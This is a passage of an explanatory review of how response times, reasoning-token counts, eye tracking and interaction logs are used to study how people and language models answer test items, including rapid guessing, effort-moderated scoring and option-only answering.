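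Suppose 1,000 students answer 3x + 7 = 22 and a researcher plots their times. If everyone tries to solve it, the plot should have one hump, perhaps at about 20 seconds, with a long tail of slower students. The plots for many real items also have a smaller hump at a few seconds. Deborah Schnipke and David Scrams described this pattern on timed computer-based tests in the 1990s. They attributed the larger hump to test-takers who were trying to solve the items, and the smaller one to those who were running out of time and picked options without working on the questions.

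A second hump of fast answers could come from students who guess or from students who find the item easy. Students who find it easy should be right more often than everyone else, while students guessing blindly among five options should be right about 20% of the time. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong checked this on a test that had no consequences for the university students taking it. The very fast answers were right about as often as chance would predict, and the slower ones were right far more often.

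Wise (2017), in *Rapid-guessing behavior*, reports that rapid guessing also occurs on high-stakes tests. He describes it as a choice to "momentarily opt out of being measured" and concludes that scoring such answers makes little sense. His description fits a bored student better than it fits Dev, who would have worked on the item if he had had time.

Rapid guesses aren't perfectly random, however. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) examined three four-option mathematics items from PISA, the survey of 15-year-olds, in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*. On two of them, the fastest students seemed to favour the middle options. If guessers choose A and D 15% of the time each, and B and C 35% each, they will be right 35% of the time when the answer is B and 15% when it is A. Accuracy near chance is therefore better evidence across many items than on one.

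### Where to set the threshold

To count rapid guesses, researchers need a threshold for each item, below which they treat an answer as a guess. They have several ways to choose it:

| Method | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | The same for every item, such as 3 seconds | Ignores how long the item takes to read |
| Percentage of mean time | Often 10% of the item's mean time, up to a limit of 10 seconds | The percentage is arbitrary |
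| Two humps | The lowest point between the humps | Many items don't have two clear humps |
| Accuracy | The last point at which the share of right answers so far equals chance | Assumes that rapid guesses are random |
| Mutual information | The time that best separates answers with different chances of being right | Works badly if people who try do little better than chance |

A fixed threshold of 3 seconds is reasonable for 3x + 7 = 22. On an item with a long passage, it would miss a student who clicked after 5 seconds, which is too soon to have read the passage. Wise and Lingling Ma proposed the percentage rule in 2012, which sets each item's threshold at a percentage of its average response time. At 10 percent, the threshold is 2 seconds for an equation that takes 20 seconds on average and 9 seconds for a passage item that takes 90.

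Holopainen and colleagues developed the mutual-information method to avoid assuming a particular shape for the times or that guesses are random. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it measures how much knowing that an answer was fast or slow reduces uncertainty about whether it was right:

information gained = H(all answers) − [share fast × H(fast answers) + share slow × H(slow answers)]

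If a proportion p of a group answers correctly, the uncertainty H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the answers are right.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 students answer the equation within 5 seconds and 20 of them are right. Of the other 900, 630 (70%) are right. Dividing the answers at 5 seconds gains about 0.069 bits. If the researcher divides them at 20 seconds, the fast group might contain the 100 guessers and another 300 students who worked through the problem quickly, with 210 of those 300 right. This gains only 0.012 bits, because the fast group mixes guessers with students who worked through the problem. A program tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that gains the most.

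Holopainen and colleagues tried three versions of the method on 98 PISA items, using data from 10,256 Finnish students. The basic version divides the times once and looks at whether answers were right. A second looks at which option students chose, and a third divides the times twice. The accuracy method produced a threshold for only 64 of the items and the two-hump method for 68. The results for the three items that the researchers examined closely, in seconds, were:

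| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 39 | 58 | 40 |
| Mutual information, basic version | 5 | 52 | 102 |
| Mutual information, using the chosen option | 45 | 14 | 102 |
| Mutual information, first of two thresholds | 132 | 51 | 7 |
| Two humps | 6 | 17 | None |
| Accuracy | None | 66 | 159 |

The researchers picked these items to show each version succeeding where the others failed, so most items may cause less trouble. But a threshold of 102 seconds on the third item would classify more than half the students as guessers. The formula finds the most informative division, which may separate slow, careful students from fast, careless ones. Someone still has to judge whether the result is a plausible limit for guessing, so the method still requires some of the judgement it was meant to replace.

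In simulations, where the researchers knew which answers were guesses, the basic version always produced a threshold. The accuracy method produced one 73% of the time and the two-hump method 78%. The basic version was least reliable on hard items, where students who tried were right about as often as guessers. The two-hump method did well when it produced a threshold, but the simulated times followed the kind of distribution it assumes.

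### Response time effort and effort-moderated scores

Once each item has a threshold, researchers can calculate a person's response time effort, a measure that Wise and Kong introduced. It is the share of the person's answers that took at least as long as the threshold for that item. If a student answers 40 items and meets or exceeds the threshold on 34 of them, her response time effort is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85.

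Researchers then have to decide what to do with the other six answers. In the effort-moderated model, which Wise and Christine DeMars published in 2006, the probability of a right answer depends on whether the person seems to have tried:

P(right) = e × P(right | θ) + (1 − e) × 1/k

Here e is 1 if the response time reached the threshold and 0 if it didn't, θ is the person's ability, and k is the number of options. P(right | θ) comes from an ordinary model of how ability and the item's difficulty affect the answer. For a rapid guess on a five-option item, the formula gives everyone a 0.2 probability of being right, whatever their ability, so the guess doesn't change the ability estimate whether it is right or wrong.

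Suppose the student got 27 of the 34 slower answers right and one of the six rapid guesses. Her ordinary score is 28 out of 40, or 70%. If the items are equally difficult, the effort-moderated estimate is based on 27 out of 34, or 79%. The adjustment reduces precision, especially for students who guess a lot. If she had worked on only ten items, the standard error of that percentage would be about 13 points.

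Wise and DeMars found that their model fitted data containing rapid guesses better than an ordinary model did. Its ability estimates also agreed better with other measures of the same students, as one would expect if the discarded answers were mostly noise.

### How much rapid guessing there is

In 2022 Joseph Rios, Jiayi Deng and Samuel Ihlenfeldt combined 25 studies of low-stakes tests taken by 443,264 people. On average, 28.3% of test-takers made at least some rapid guesses, and 6.89% of all answers were rapid guesses. These guesses lowered the average scores of groups by 0.13 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 45th.

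On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, such as the one PISA was built on, 0.13 standard deviations is 13 points. If students in two countries guessed equally often, the loss would largely cancel out in a comparison between them. The comparison would be misleading if one country's students guessed on 2% of items and the other's on 10%, because part of the gap in scores would reflect a difference in effort. The averages also depend on the thresholds researchers chose in each study, and the size of the distortion varied with the subject of the test and how they removed the guesses.

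### Slow guesses, fast experts and weaker students

A threshold can't detect someone who stares out of the window for 40 seconds and then picks an option at random. Counts of rapid guesses therefore miss some disengaged answers, and a response time effort of 1.00 doesn't show that a student tried on every item.

The opposite mistake is to treat fast, competent work as guessing. Anna might solve the equation in her head within 4 seconds, and Carla might remember the answer just as quickly. A group's accuracy shows when this is happening. If 100 students answer a five-option item faster than the threshold and 60 are right, perhaps 50 knew the answer and 50 guessed, with 10 of the guessers lucky. The researcher can see that the threshold is too high, but can't tell which of the 60 were lucky.

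Removing all of a person's answers from the data is riskier than discounting single answers. Researchers commonly exclude anyone whose response time effort is below 0.90, which would remove the student with 0.85. Suppose 900 students try throughout and average 70%, while 100 guess on many items and average 45%, though they would have averaged 55% if they had tried. The recorded average is 67.5%, but it would have been 68.5% if everyone had tried. Excluding the 100 gives 70%, which is further from 68.5% than the recorded average is. In simulations published in 2017, Rios, Guo, Mao and Liu found that excluding unmotivated people could inflate an average by as much as 0.42 standard deviations when ability was related to effort.

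The effort-moderated model avoids the worst of this problem because it keeps everyone's other answers. It can still mislead if students glance at an item, see that they can't do it and guess. Their six rapid guesses would then be on items they would mostly have got wrong, so 79% would be too high. Scores with and without the adjustment are therefore more informative together than either alone.

### When more time goes with success

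Above the threshold, a long response time can mean that the test-taker worked carefully or found the task difficult. Frank Goldhammer, Johannes Naumann and colleagues examined both possibilities in 2014. They used data from 1,020 adults who worked on computer-based reading and problem-solving tasks in the German field test of PIAAC, the survey of adult skills.

Spending more time was associated with success in problem solving, especially on harder tasks, but with failure in reading, especially on easy tasks. Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work was routine. A fluent reader finds a phone number on a page almost automatically, so a long search is a sign of difficulty. Someone working out how to use unfamiliar software has to plan and check, and may have skipped a step by stopping early.

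Extra time was also less strongly linked to success among better problem solvers, and more strongly linked to failure among better readers. The readers weren't assigned to different times at random, and whatever made the text hard for them probably caused both the delay and the error. The results therefore don't show that giving people more time would make them read worse.

The same number of seconds can therefore have opposite meanings on two tasks, or for two people on the same task. To use times as evidence of method, a researcher needs to know in advance how long each method should take. That was possible with the German second-graders whose fast answers contradicted their claims to have added and subtracted. It would be much harder with 3x + 7 = 22, where Anna's algebra and Ben's checking of the options might each take about 10 seconds.

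### Counting a model's tokens

The number of reasoning tokens a language model produces before its answer is the nearest counterpart to a person's response time. Elapsed time is a poor measure because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, it depends more on the hardware than on the effort the model puts into the problem. A 600-token trace takes 12 seconds on a system that produces 50 tokens per second and 3 seconds on one that produces 200. Heavy traffic or a slow connection can also add delay without changing the trace.

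Models divide text into tokens differently, so 500 tokens from one model may cover more text than 500 from another. Comparing one model's token counts across items is therefore safer than comparing counts between models.

Rapid guessing has no clear equivalent in these counts. A person who answers after a second can't have read a long item, but a language model processes the whole item before it produces its first token. A model that writes no reasoning may therefore still have solved the problem, just as Anna solves the equation in her head.

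In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT gave people and models the same problems from seven types of task, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with coloured grids. The models tended to use more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that for the model DeepSeek-R1 the study found an average correlation between tokens and human times of 0.57 among problems of the same type, and a correlation of 0.97 between the averages for the different types. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only seven averages and the types ranged from simple sums to difficult puzzles.

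Later studies have tested whether the relationship holds elsewhere. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026; first released in 2025), 1,854 people compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models did the same task. There were no right answers, but Davidson made some choices harder by putting the same slur in both posts. People took 31% longer on these choices, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

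For individual decisions, the correlations between human response times and trace lengths in tokens were 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual people and posts, which helps show what kinds of choice are difficult. But a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in times, so trace length is a poor predictor of how long a particular person would take over a particular pair.

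Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Arthur first removed the effect of item length, because people take longer to read longer items. The correlations between people's response times and the thinking effort of seven reasoning models then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

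DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, wrote out its steps when asked and reached a correlation of 0.20. The difference from the closely related DeepSeek-R1, at 0.33, was not statistically significant, so part of the match may come from harder items prompting more text. Arthur also found that a single run is a noisy measure. For one model, averaging token counts over 25 runs at the developer's recommended settings raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

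The relationship largely disappeared when the task was to judge made-up words. In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In a second experiment, participants matched an invented word to one of two real ones. The researchers ran two reasoning models on both experiments, with and without an instruction to answer as a native speaker. The eight resulting correlations with human response times ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was statistically significant.

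Even that one could easily be luck. If there were no relationship, eight independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). With 50 items in each experiment, though, Chen and colleagues could have missed a modest correlation. The negative result makes sense if people judge these words by how they sound or look. Such judgments would involve few steps to write down, so a longer trace needn't correspond to anything that slows a person.

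### Why similar effort doesn't mean similar steps

Two people's response times can correlate even when they use different methods. Suppose Anna and Ben solve equations on a multiple-choice test, Anna by algebra and Ben by substituting each option for x. Both will take longer on 17x + 46 = 301 than on 3x + 7 = 22, because Anna has to subtract 46 from 301 and divide 255 by 17, while Ben has to multiply each option by 17 and add 46. Over 50 such equations their times could correlate strongly, because larger numbers make both methods harder. A correlation between a person's response times and the number of tokens a model generates could arise in the same way.

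De Varda and colleagues defend the correlation as a fact about how effort varies with difficulty. It is a useful fact, but they don't claim that people and models take the same steps. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the tokens measure effort at all. They changed the length of a model's traces, and in one condition removed them, but accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that models have learned from training examples to write more about problems that look hard.

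This experiment shows that the model often didn't need the tokens it wrote. The evidence is weaker for tasks that are easy for the model, such as short sums, because accuracy has little room to change there, just as a person who can add 3 and 4 won't do better with an extra minute.

Hu and Wang changed the effort setting of two models to test whether the match with human times changed. Across six tasks, the average correlation was almost identical at low, medium and high effort, and they conclude that the match is a stable result of training. But they also say that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the traces, and the setting hardly changed the number of tokens in arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference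 as if it did.

Their results on arithmetic are more convincing. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the kind of sum people find harder, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Vankov and colleagues had found similar token counts for one-digit and two-digit sums, but they looked at only 12 problems. The token counts seem to follow the difficulty of the sums, whatever method the models use.

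Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data on the coloured-grid puzzles. Again, puzzles that took people longer tended to produce longer traces from models. But this correlation does not show how successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle differ. Among people, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, while among models, failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than successful ones.

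Some people apparently gave up early, as they typically made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep writing, and their failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. The pattern was also less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where longer attempts were more successful for both people and models when he analysed the two groups separately.

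A long trace also means different things for different models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 93.3% of problems in its best group and 44.4% in the group with the longest traces. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right on 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. Harder problems probably produced many of the longest traces, so these figures don't show that writing more caused the errors. As with Goldhammer's adults, a researcher has to know the task and the solver before treating extra effort as a good or bad sign.

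*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that differences in trace length, like differences in response time, needn't reflect the mechanism a researcher wants to study. To learn about the mechanism, researchers can change something that should affect how long one method takes but not another. For 3x + 7 = 22, they could move the right answer from the first option to the last. Ben would have to test more options and should take longer, while Anna's time should hardly change. They could make the same change for a model, run each version of the question many times and compare the token counts. If the count rose steadily as the answer moved down the list, the model would probably be working through the options in order.

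## What does eye tracking reveal about how people read test items?

Eye tracking shows which parts of an item a student looks at, in what order and for how long. Researchers can use it to tell whether a student read the question before turning to the options or kept moving between the two. It doesn't record what the student was thinking, and the same eye movements can fit more than one way of solving the item.

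### What an eye tracker measures

When people read, their eyes alternate between brief stops, called fixations, and jumps, called saccades. An eye tracker is a camera system that estimates where someone is looking, typically between 60 and 1,000 times a second.

Researchers mark areas of interest on the screen, such as the stem and each option. For each area, they count the fixations, total their duration, and count the test-taker's returns to it, called revisits. The order in which the test-taker visits the areas is called the scan path.

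To interpret these measures, researchers rely on the eye-mind assumption that people are processing whatever they are looking at. *Can’t help processing numbers with text* points out that people can also process things without looking directly at them. But it cites evidence that people look longer at sums that require carrying, which suggests that looking times reflect mental work.

### What algebra and trying the options would look like

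Suppose the options 3, 5, 9, 12 and 15 appear in a column below 3x + 7 = 22. Anna solves the equation and then reads down the column until she finds her answer. Ben goes back to the equation to test each option:

- **Anna:** equation → 3 → 5
- **Ben:** equation → 3 → equation → 5 → equation

Ben revisits the equation twice and Anna never does. She should also spend longer on the equation before she first looks at an option. But if Ben remembers the equation, his scan path will match Anna's. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Statistical Reasoning With Tree Diagrams* makes the general point that people can carry out a strategy without the matching eye movements if they know what the numbers are and where to find them. Anna might also glance back to check her answer, which would make her scan path more like Ben's.

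A harder equation would make the two methods easier to tell apart. With the same options, the answer to 17x + 46 = 301 is 15, the last in the column, so Ben would have to test all five options and would probably need to look back at the equation each time. The options should also be well spaced, because an error of half a degree in the measured direction of gaze shifts the recorded position by about 6 millimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away.

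*Students' strategies in simple equation solving* describes a computerised test of 311 students aged 13 to 17. The younger students mostly inserted numbers, as Ben did, while the older ones typically used rules.

### Predicting right and wrong answers from eye movements

Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, studied multiple-choice questions about patients that are meant to measure clinical reasoning. They expected a student who reasons like a doctor to read about the patient, form a hypothesis, look at the options and then return to the description to check. If students got items right by starting from the options, that would be evidence against interpreting the scores as measures of clinical reasoning.

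The researchers tracked the eye movements of 26 students in their final months of medical school in the United States. Each student answered 38 items with five or six options. Of the 988 responses, 732 were right. The researchers calculated 119 features of each response, nearly all measures of eye movements. They used 80% of the responses to train a program, called a classifier, to predict whether an answer was right, and tested it on the rest.

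| Information used by the classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predicts a right answer) | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Response time, number of options and which student answered | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| All 119 features | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| The nine most useful features | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of a program's predictions of a given kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual cases of that kind that it finds. The figures in the top row show that both are averages weighted by the numbers of right and wrong answers, so recall here is the share of all responses that the program classified correctly. Eye movements raised that share by only two or three percentage points, or about five of the 198 test responses.

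The increase in precision is more informative. The program with eye movements identified some wrong answers, which a program that always predicts a right answer cannot do. Eye movements therefore seem to contain some information about whether an answer is right, but not enough to judge a single response with confidence. The test responses came from the same students and items as the training responses, so the result may not hold for new students or items.

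Of the nine most useful features, eight described eye movements and the other was the number of options. When students answered wrongly, they tended to look at the options earlier, return to them more often and take longer to answer after first seeing them. When they answered correctly, they did more of their looking at the options on the second visit. Yaneva and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are associated with working from the options back to the stem.

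### A flawed item or a student who doesn't know?

Students who don't know the answer could produce this pattern on a good item. A student who recognises the disease from the description has little reason to keep going back to it, while one who doesn't may search the options for a clue, return to the description to see whether any of them fit, and still get the item wrong.

Yaneva and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found that eye movements improved the predictions even when the classifier's input identified the student. This suggests that individual students worked differently on different items, as one would expect if their method depended on what they knew.

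An item is more suspect if students get it right by going to the options early and working backwards. Yaneva and colleagues found the opposite on average across 38 items, which is mildly reassuring about the test as a whole. A few of the items could still be bad, but the study had only about 19 right answers per item, too few to examine items individually.

To test whether reading order causes errors, researchers could hide the options from a random half of the students until they had read the stem. Hiding the options should raise scores if going to them too early causes errors, but should make little difference if the students don't know the disease.

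### Looking longer at the chosen option

A student who looks at an option for a long time may not be working backwards from it. In *Tracking the Decision Making Process in Multiple-Choice Assessment*, Lindner, Eitel and colleagues (2014) gave 21 four-option questions about the brain to 14 psychology students and 12 students of economics or law. Afterwards, the students marked which other options they had been unable to rule out.

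| | Options ruled out | Options considered but not chosen | Chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 1.0 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Economics and law students | 1.4 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

Students in both groups looked increasingly at the option they would choose shortly before they answered. The researchers can't tell whether the students were still deciding or were checking a decision they had already made. Either way, eye movements can indicate which option a student favours, but not why.

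Among the psychology students, the share of option-viewing time spent on correct answers correlated 0.85 with test scores. A high correlation is unsurprising if people look longest at whatever they choose, because students who choose more correct answers will then also spend more time looking at them.

When psychology students answered wrongly, 23% of the time they spent looking at the options went to the correct answer, compared with 19% for the other group. Lindner and colleagues interpret this as a sign of partial knowledge, which a score of zero doesn't reflect.

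### How options change what people look at

Queiroz, Specian Junior and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of cognitive workload between very short answer questions and multiple-choice questions*, tested the effect of removing the answer options. They prepared 40 medical questions in both formats, and 34 final-year students in Brazil answered half by choosing an option and half by typing a short answer. Specialists marked the essential information in each stem as the areas of interest.

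Students fixated on this information 85 times per question when they had to type an answer and 65 times when they chose from options. They also returned to it more often, 27 times compared with 18. Queiroz and colleagues conclude that typing an answer takes more mental effort. That may be right, but the areas of interest didn't include the options, so the researchers didn't count fixations on them. Students may have worked just as hard on the multiple-choice version, with some of that effort going into the options.

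Answer options may also direct people's attention within the stem, sometimes to the wrong place. On a question about a chest X-ray, students without options concentrated on the side with the collapsed lung. Those with options looked at more of the image, including the area near the tip of the heart, perhaps because one option was a procedure on the sac around the heart. Only 19% answered correctly in either format, and the researchers present this case as an illustration, not as a systematic result.

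### Fast and slow readers

Akbaş, Çorbacı and Kahraman (2026), in *Item Processing Patterns of Test-Takers in a Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Test*, recorded 159 trainee teachers in Turkey answering ten English items. They measured how long each person spent on every line of text and every option, then used a statistical model to group people with similar times. The trainees fell into fast and slow groups on five items, and into fast, moderate and slow groups on the other five.

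On six of the ten items, the fast group was significantly more likely than the slow group to answer correctly. On one gap-fill item, 89% of the fast group answered correctly, compared with 46% of the moderate group and 38% of the slow group. Slow readers spent more time on the options than on the stem, while fast readers divided their time more evenly.

This resembles the pattern among the medical students and is equally ambiguous, since weak English could cause both slow reading and wrong answers. The groups differed mainly in overall speed, which researchers could have measured without an eye tracker. Akbaş and colleagues warn that fast reading can indicate low effort, but low effort can't be the main explanation on items where the fast group did best.

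### What eye tracking and verbal reports each miss

*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* describes 36 Chinese university students filling gaps in English texts from a list of words. Seventeen had their eyes tracked, nine thought aloud and ten explained each choice immediately after making it. The researchers judged that they could identify 13 of 47 known reading strategies from eye movements alone, including rereading, scanning for a word, reading the questions before the passage and changing an answer. The other 34 included making predictions, using background knowledge and having a reason for a choice.

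The researchers then compared the methods on a gap where the answer was "traditional", before the word "festivals":

| What the reader did | Eye tracking (one reader) | Thinking aloud (one reader) | Report after the choice (nine readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the word list | Showed the order and timing | Missed a quick search | Gave little detail |
| Realised that the gap needed an adjective | Suggested by a change in the scan path | Said so | Nobody mentioned it |
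| Used the earlier word "Thanksgiving" | Could show a look at the word, but not its use | Said so | One reader mentioned it |
| Recognised a familiar phrase | Known only from her later report | Suggested by his wording | Most readers showed this |

The eye-tracked reader looked at the words before the gap, read down the list, glanced at "festivals" and went straight to "traditional". The researchers think she first expected a noun and then corrected herself. This is plausible, but they inferred it from her eye movements, whereas the reader who thought aloud said he needed an adjective. Different people used each method, so some of the differences may be due to the readers rather than the methods.

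Eye tracking can also change how people read. Thirteen of the 17 students said it had affected them negatively, though most described the effect as small or temporary. One tried not to look at any word for too long because she knew the researchers were tracking her eyes.

Combining the methods fills some of these gaps. Suvorov used eye movements, verbal reports and scores to study 40 people taking an English listening test. The test-takers used test-taking tricks more often on ordinary multiple-choice items than on items where they had to mark each option true or false. These tricks affected their scores in both formats.

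### Why attention weights are not gaze

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that uses numbers called attention weights. As the model processes each piece of text, the weights determine how much information it takes from each of the other pieces available to it. A large weight on the 7 in 3x + 7 = 22 is not necessarily equivalent to a person's long look at the 7.

The comparison is misleading because a model receives the whole item as input whatever its attention weights are, whereas Ben almost certainly hasn't read the stem if he never looks at it. A transformer also has many sets of attention weights in successive layers, and no single set corresponds to a person's gaze. After the first layer, the model's representation at the 7 already includes information from other parts of the equation.

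A large weight also doesn't show that something affected the answer. Suppose a model takes a weighted average of the values at two positions, and both values are 4. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 4) = 4, and swapping the weights still gives 4.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found something similar in trained networks. Very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions, and the weights often didn't correlate with other measures of which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights performed poorly on a further test, so finding alternatives did not prove the original weights useless. Both papers used recurrent networks, an older design, so neither settles the question for today's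 transformers.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) avoids the dispute by recommending input saliency methods, which were designed to estimate which words influenced an answer. Changing part of the item is a more direct test, because it shows whether the answer depends on that part.

### Removing the question

Researchers can give a model only the options, without the stem, and see whether it picks the right one. With four options, blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. A higher score means that the options contain clues to the answer, or that the model has memorized the item.

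Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to find correct answers from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave the options to 12 existing models that had no such training. All of them scored well above chance.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to repair a test in which some items could be answered without the question. He started with 11,990 items from an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually got right this way. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored only 20%, but some stronger models still did far better than chance.

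| Test | Model | Score without the question | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Small model trained on options | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options | Small model trained on options | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | Small model trained on options | 34% | 10% |
| ARC, school science questions | GPT-5 | 56% | About 25% |
| Judges' exam, after filtering | GPT-5.6 | 52% | 25% |
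| Judges' exam, after filtering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Judges' exam, after filtering | Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 25% |

Llama's result shows why chance isn't always the right comparison. It chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items. Choosing A that often would produce a score of about 29% whatever the options said, so Llama's score is no evidence that it used their content. Adjusting for position preference in the same way barely changes the result for GPT-5.6, which chose the four positions about equally often.

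An item isn't always bad if people can answer it correctly without seeing the question. One exam question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", while a distractor says "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the law could recognise the correct wording from the options alone. Ovcharov didn't test people with only the options, so it is unclear how well a trained lawyer would do.

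Balepur and colleagues also read the models' reasoning traces. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing the only option that wasn't found in a kitchen. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out implausible options or tried to guess the missing question. On the school science items, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it didn't. Answering without the question is an extreme form of working from the options to the stem, and it can require real knowledge. The traces passed several checks, but they are still only weak evidence of what the models did.

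Some formats prevent models from working out the answer from the options alone. Ovcharov found that models scored at chance on LEXam, another set of law questions, when they saw the options without the question. LEXam's options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without them.

A model that scores well without the stem may still use the stem when it has one. GPT-5.6 answered about 96% of a sample of the filtered exam items correctly when it could see the stems, so it was clearly using them for many items. To test whether a model uses the stem of a particular item, researchers can keep the options and change the stem so that a different option is correct. For example, changing 3x + 7 = 22 to 3x + 7 = 34 changes the answer from 5 to 9. A model that still chose 5 would probably be relying on the options or on a remembered answer.

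## What do log files of interactive tasks reveal?

Log files record what test-takers did in an interactive task and in what order. Researchers can often tell from them whether someone explored a problem systematically, but not whether the person understood why that method works.

Many of the logs researchers study come from PISA, a survey of 15-year-olds, and PIAAC, a survey of adult skills that includes tasks in simulated email programs, web browsers and spreadsheets.

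### The climate-control task

One PISA task from 2012 gives students an air conditioner without instructions. *ProcData* (2020), a paper on software for analysing such logs, reproduces the screen. It has three sliders, called the top, central and bottom controls. Students set them, click "Apply" and see what happens to the temperature and humidity. They then draw lines from each control to whatever it affects, and only this diagram counts towards the score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Complex Problem-Solving Process Data*, print part of one student's log:

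| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start |
| 29.5 | Apply, with top at 2, central at 0, bottom at 0 |
| 32.4 | Apply, with all three at 0 |
| 35.2 | Reset |
| 36.2 | Apply, with all three at 0 |
| … | … |
| 58.0 | Draw line from top control to temperature |
| 59.1 | Draw line from central control to humidity |
| 59.6 | Draw line from bottom control to humidity |
| 61.5 | Finish, with the right answer |

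The top slider affects the temperature, and the other two affect the humidity. The log records their positions only when the student clicks "Apply", so it doesn't show whether she moved one back and forth while deciding.

The sound way to find the links is to move one control at a time. Three controls and two outcomes make six possible links, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible diagrams. Suppose a student moves the top and central controls together, and both temperature and humidity change. Either control or both could have changed the temperature, and the same is true of the humidity, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible explanations. If she moves only the top control and only the temperature changes, she learns that this control affects temperature and not humidity. Three such trials, one for each control, show which of the six links exist.

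### Scoring a log for the strategy

*Process Data*, a training module by Zhang, He and Kwon, recodes each click on "Apply" as three numbers, so that 1_0_0 means the student moved only the top control. A program can then search for trials with one control moved and the other two in their neutral positions. *Taking a Closer Look* (Stadler, Fischer and Greiff, 2019) used a similar rule for another task and gave credit only to students who had varied every control by itself.

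A rule like this can miss a good method. A student who applies 1_0_0, then 1_1_0, then 1_1_1 adds one control at a time and can work out each one's effect by comparing the results. She gets no credit for the strategy if the rule requires the other controls to be at neutral.

Still, in the module's data, 85% of students who varied one control at a time drew the right diagram, compared with 19% of those who didn't. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds*, had already found a strong relationship between this strategy and success on the task. Students who used the strategy also tended to do better on PISA's problem-solving test as a whole, and countries where more students used it tended to have higher scores.

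Some of the 19% may have used another method that works, but luck could explain much of that figure. A student who assumes that each control affects exactly one thing has only eight diagrams to choose from, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

Stadler's study shows that using the strategy doesn't fully explain who succeeds. In it, 1,399 Finnish ninth-graders tried to work out how three kinds of training affected a handball team's motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. Of the 733 students who didn't use the strategy, only 21 solved the task. But 143 of the 666 who did use it (21%) also failed, even though they had run the right experiments and had spent about as long and taken about as many actions as those who succeeded. Perhaps they misread the results or forgot one before drawing the diagram, but a count of actions can't distinguish these explanations.

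### Turning raw records into actions

The climate-control log is unusually tidy. Many PIAAC logs need more work, as Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, show with the task in which people sort replies to a party invitation into folders. About half of the 1,340 Americans who took it got full marks. One person's log begins like this:

| Milliseconds | Record | After cleaning |
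|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Kept |
| 32,467 | Drag message 101 | Kept |
| 35,562 | View "Can Come" folder | Removed |
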